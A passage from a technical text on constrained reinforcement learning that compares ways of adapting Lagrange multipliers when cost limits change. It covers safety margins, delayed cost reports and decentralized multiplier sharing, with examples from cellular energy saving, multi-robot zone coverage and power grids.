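With 125 or 150 users, degradation exceeded 5% even with every cell on. ATTUNE's multiplier rose to the top of its range, and degradation was 10.7% with 125 users and 27.6% with 150. A simple rule that stopped switching cells off when traffic was very high did better, at 9.2% and 24.3%. An operator who expects sudden overloads would need such a rule as well as the multiplier.

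The policy must also be trained under conditions similar to those it will meet. Ko and colleagues trained the energy-saving application with 75 users, then ran it with 100 users alongside a partner trained with 100. Only 12 of 20 pairs reached the target. For two of the five seeds, the multiplier range did not go high enough.

### Adding a safety margin

Tracking a target closely does not guarantee that the average stays below the limit. With a new partner, all 20 pairs came within half a percentage point of the 5% target, but three exceeded it, by up to 0.07 percentage points. Ko and colleagues then set the target to 4.8% while keeping the limit at 5%, and all 20 pairs met the limit.

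This result applies to averages over 15 cycles after the initial adjustment. The identity gives the margin needed to cover the worst case. If the range of λ spans a factor of 50, α = 0.5 and the target is 4.8%, a margin of 0.2 percentage points guarantees that the average meets the limit only over about 190 cycles or more, and only if λ never reaches the top of its range. A margin chosen from measurements can be much smaller than the worst case requires, but the operator has to check it under the expected conditions. Such a margin also helps little just after a large change.

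### Choosing between the three approaches

If the limit may change after deployment, an operator can use a limit-conditioned policy, use a multiplier-conditioned policy, or keep training with a primal-dual method. The table compares these options in the running example with α = 0.04 and, for continued training, η = 0.01. The violations are calculated as if the policy's learned mapping were exact.

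| Method | Positive violation, 0.5 → 0.3 | Positive violation, 0.3 → 0.5 | Corrects a wrong mapping | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit input | 0 | 0 | no | none |
| Multiplier input | 5 | 0 | yes | cost |
| Continued training | 16.2 | 11.2 | yes | states, actions, reward and cost |

A policy that takes the limit as input adapts fastest to a new limit if its mapping from limits to behavior is accurate. If its cost is 15% above the limit after tightening, its accumulated violation exceeds that of the policy that takes the multiplier as input within about 100 updates. Correcting the limit input using measured costs removes this error, as the ATTUNE tests showed, but the operator then has to measure the cost as well.

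A proportional gain of 3 reduces the violations of continued training to 5.7 and 0.7. Taking the multiplier as an input therefore has only a small advantage over a well-tuned controller at this step size, although a policy that does so can use a larger α. Its weights also stay fixed, so the operator can test it at many values of λ before deployment. However, changing λ can only select among behaviours the policy learned in training. If the environment changes so much that none of them works well, the policy needs more training.

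Even a moderate change can justify adjusting the policy. ACCORD recalibrates the energy-saving application for each new partner before deployment. In tests with new partners, it saved 26.0% of energy at an average degradation of 4.5%, while ATTUNE saved 25.2% with a target of 5%. Recalibration gave better service and saved more energy, but it had to be done separately for every pair.

### Late and missing cost measurements

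Any method that corrects λ during operation depends on timely cost measurements. If each cost report in the running example arrives 10 updates late, the largest dual step size that keeps the multiplier-conditioned policy stable drops from 2 to about 0.15. With a delay of 50 updates, it drops to about 0.03, which is below the usual step size of α = 0.04, so the swings in λ would grow. An operator with slow measurements therefore has to use a smaller step size, which makes λ adjust more slowly.

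After the limit changes, the operator also has to choose which limit to compare late reports with. Using the limit in force when the cost arose suits accounting, but it delays the response. If the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and reports are 10 updates late, the first 10 reports show no violation of the old limit, so λ does not change. The agent's cost stays 0.2 above the new limit for those 10 updates, which adds 2 to the total violation. Comparing every report with the new limit avoids this delay.

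*Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) studies a team of robots that has to keep several zones occupied for given shares of the time. Each robot can see only whether it is in a zone itself, and communication links between robots come and go, so some measurements may never reach it. No robot has complete information for calculating the multipliers, so each keeps its own copy of them.

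The robots share information by gossip. For each zone and time step, a robot sends its neighbours one bit, which is 1 if it knows that some robot was there. A robot that receives a 1 records the visit and passes the message on. Every 100 steps, each robot updates its multipliers from the reports it has received. It treats unreported visits as if they hadn't happened, so missing reports make its multipliers too high and give the zone more attention than it needs.

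With a limit on cost, the same rule would have the opposite effect. If the agent treats a missing cost report as zero cost, λ falls and the agent becomes less cautious. It is safer to leave λ unchanged until the report arrives or to use a high cost estimate in the meantime.

Because λ adds up past violations, errors from lost reports would also add up. Agorio and colleagues prevent this by shrinking each multiplier by a fraction μ at every update, so that old errors fade. The expected error in a robot's multiplier is then at most

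αh/(μT₀p),

where h is the largest number of links a message may have to cross and p is the probability that a link works at a given step. In their experiment, α was 0.5, μ was 0.01 and T₀ was 100. If messages had to cross up to four links that each worked half the time, the bound would be 4. Halving p would double it.

Shrinking the multiplier weakens the constraint, as in the earlier methods that do this. With M zones, the theorem guarantees only that each zone's share of time falls short of its requirement by at most √(μM). For six zones and μ = 0.01, the shortfall could be as large as 24 percentage points, so a zone that needs only 10% or 20% coverage could get none and the guarantee would still hold. Agorio and colleagues show that adding √(μM) to every requirement restores the exact guarantee if the stricter requirements are still feasible. A smaller μ would reduce the possible shortfall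 but let communication errors last longer.

The simulated robots did much better than this bound. Five robots patrolled six zones that required between 10% and 60% coverage, and they met every requirement in all five runs of 40,000 steps. They could communicate when they had a clear line of sight or were within 5 metres of each other. When Agorio and colleagues reduced this distance to below about 4 metres, at least one zone fell short of its requirement.

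In the power-grid simulations, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues have neighbouring buildings share multipliers instead of cost reports. Each building updates its own λ from its grid use, then moves it towards its neighbours' average. Operating costs with this exchange were within 0.2% of those under a central controller. When buildings didn't share multipliers, λ reached the cap of 15 in two buildings with high demand, and the district stayed under the grid limit only by postponing demand indefinitely.
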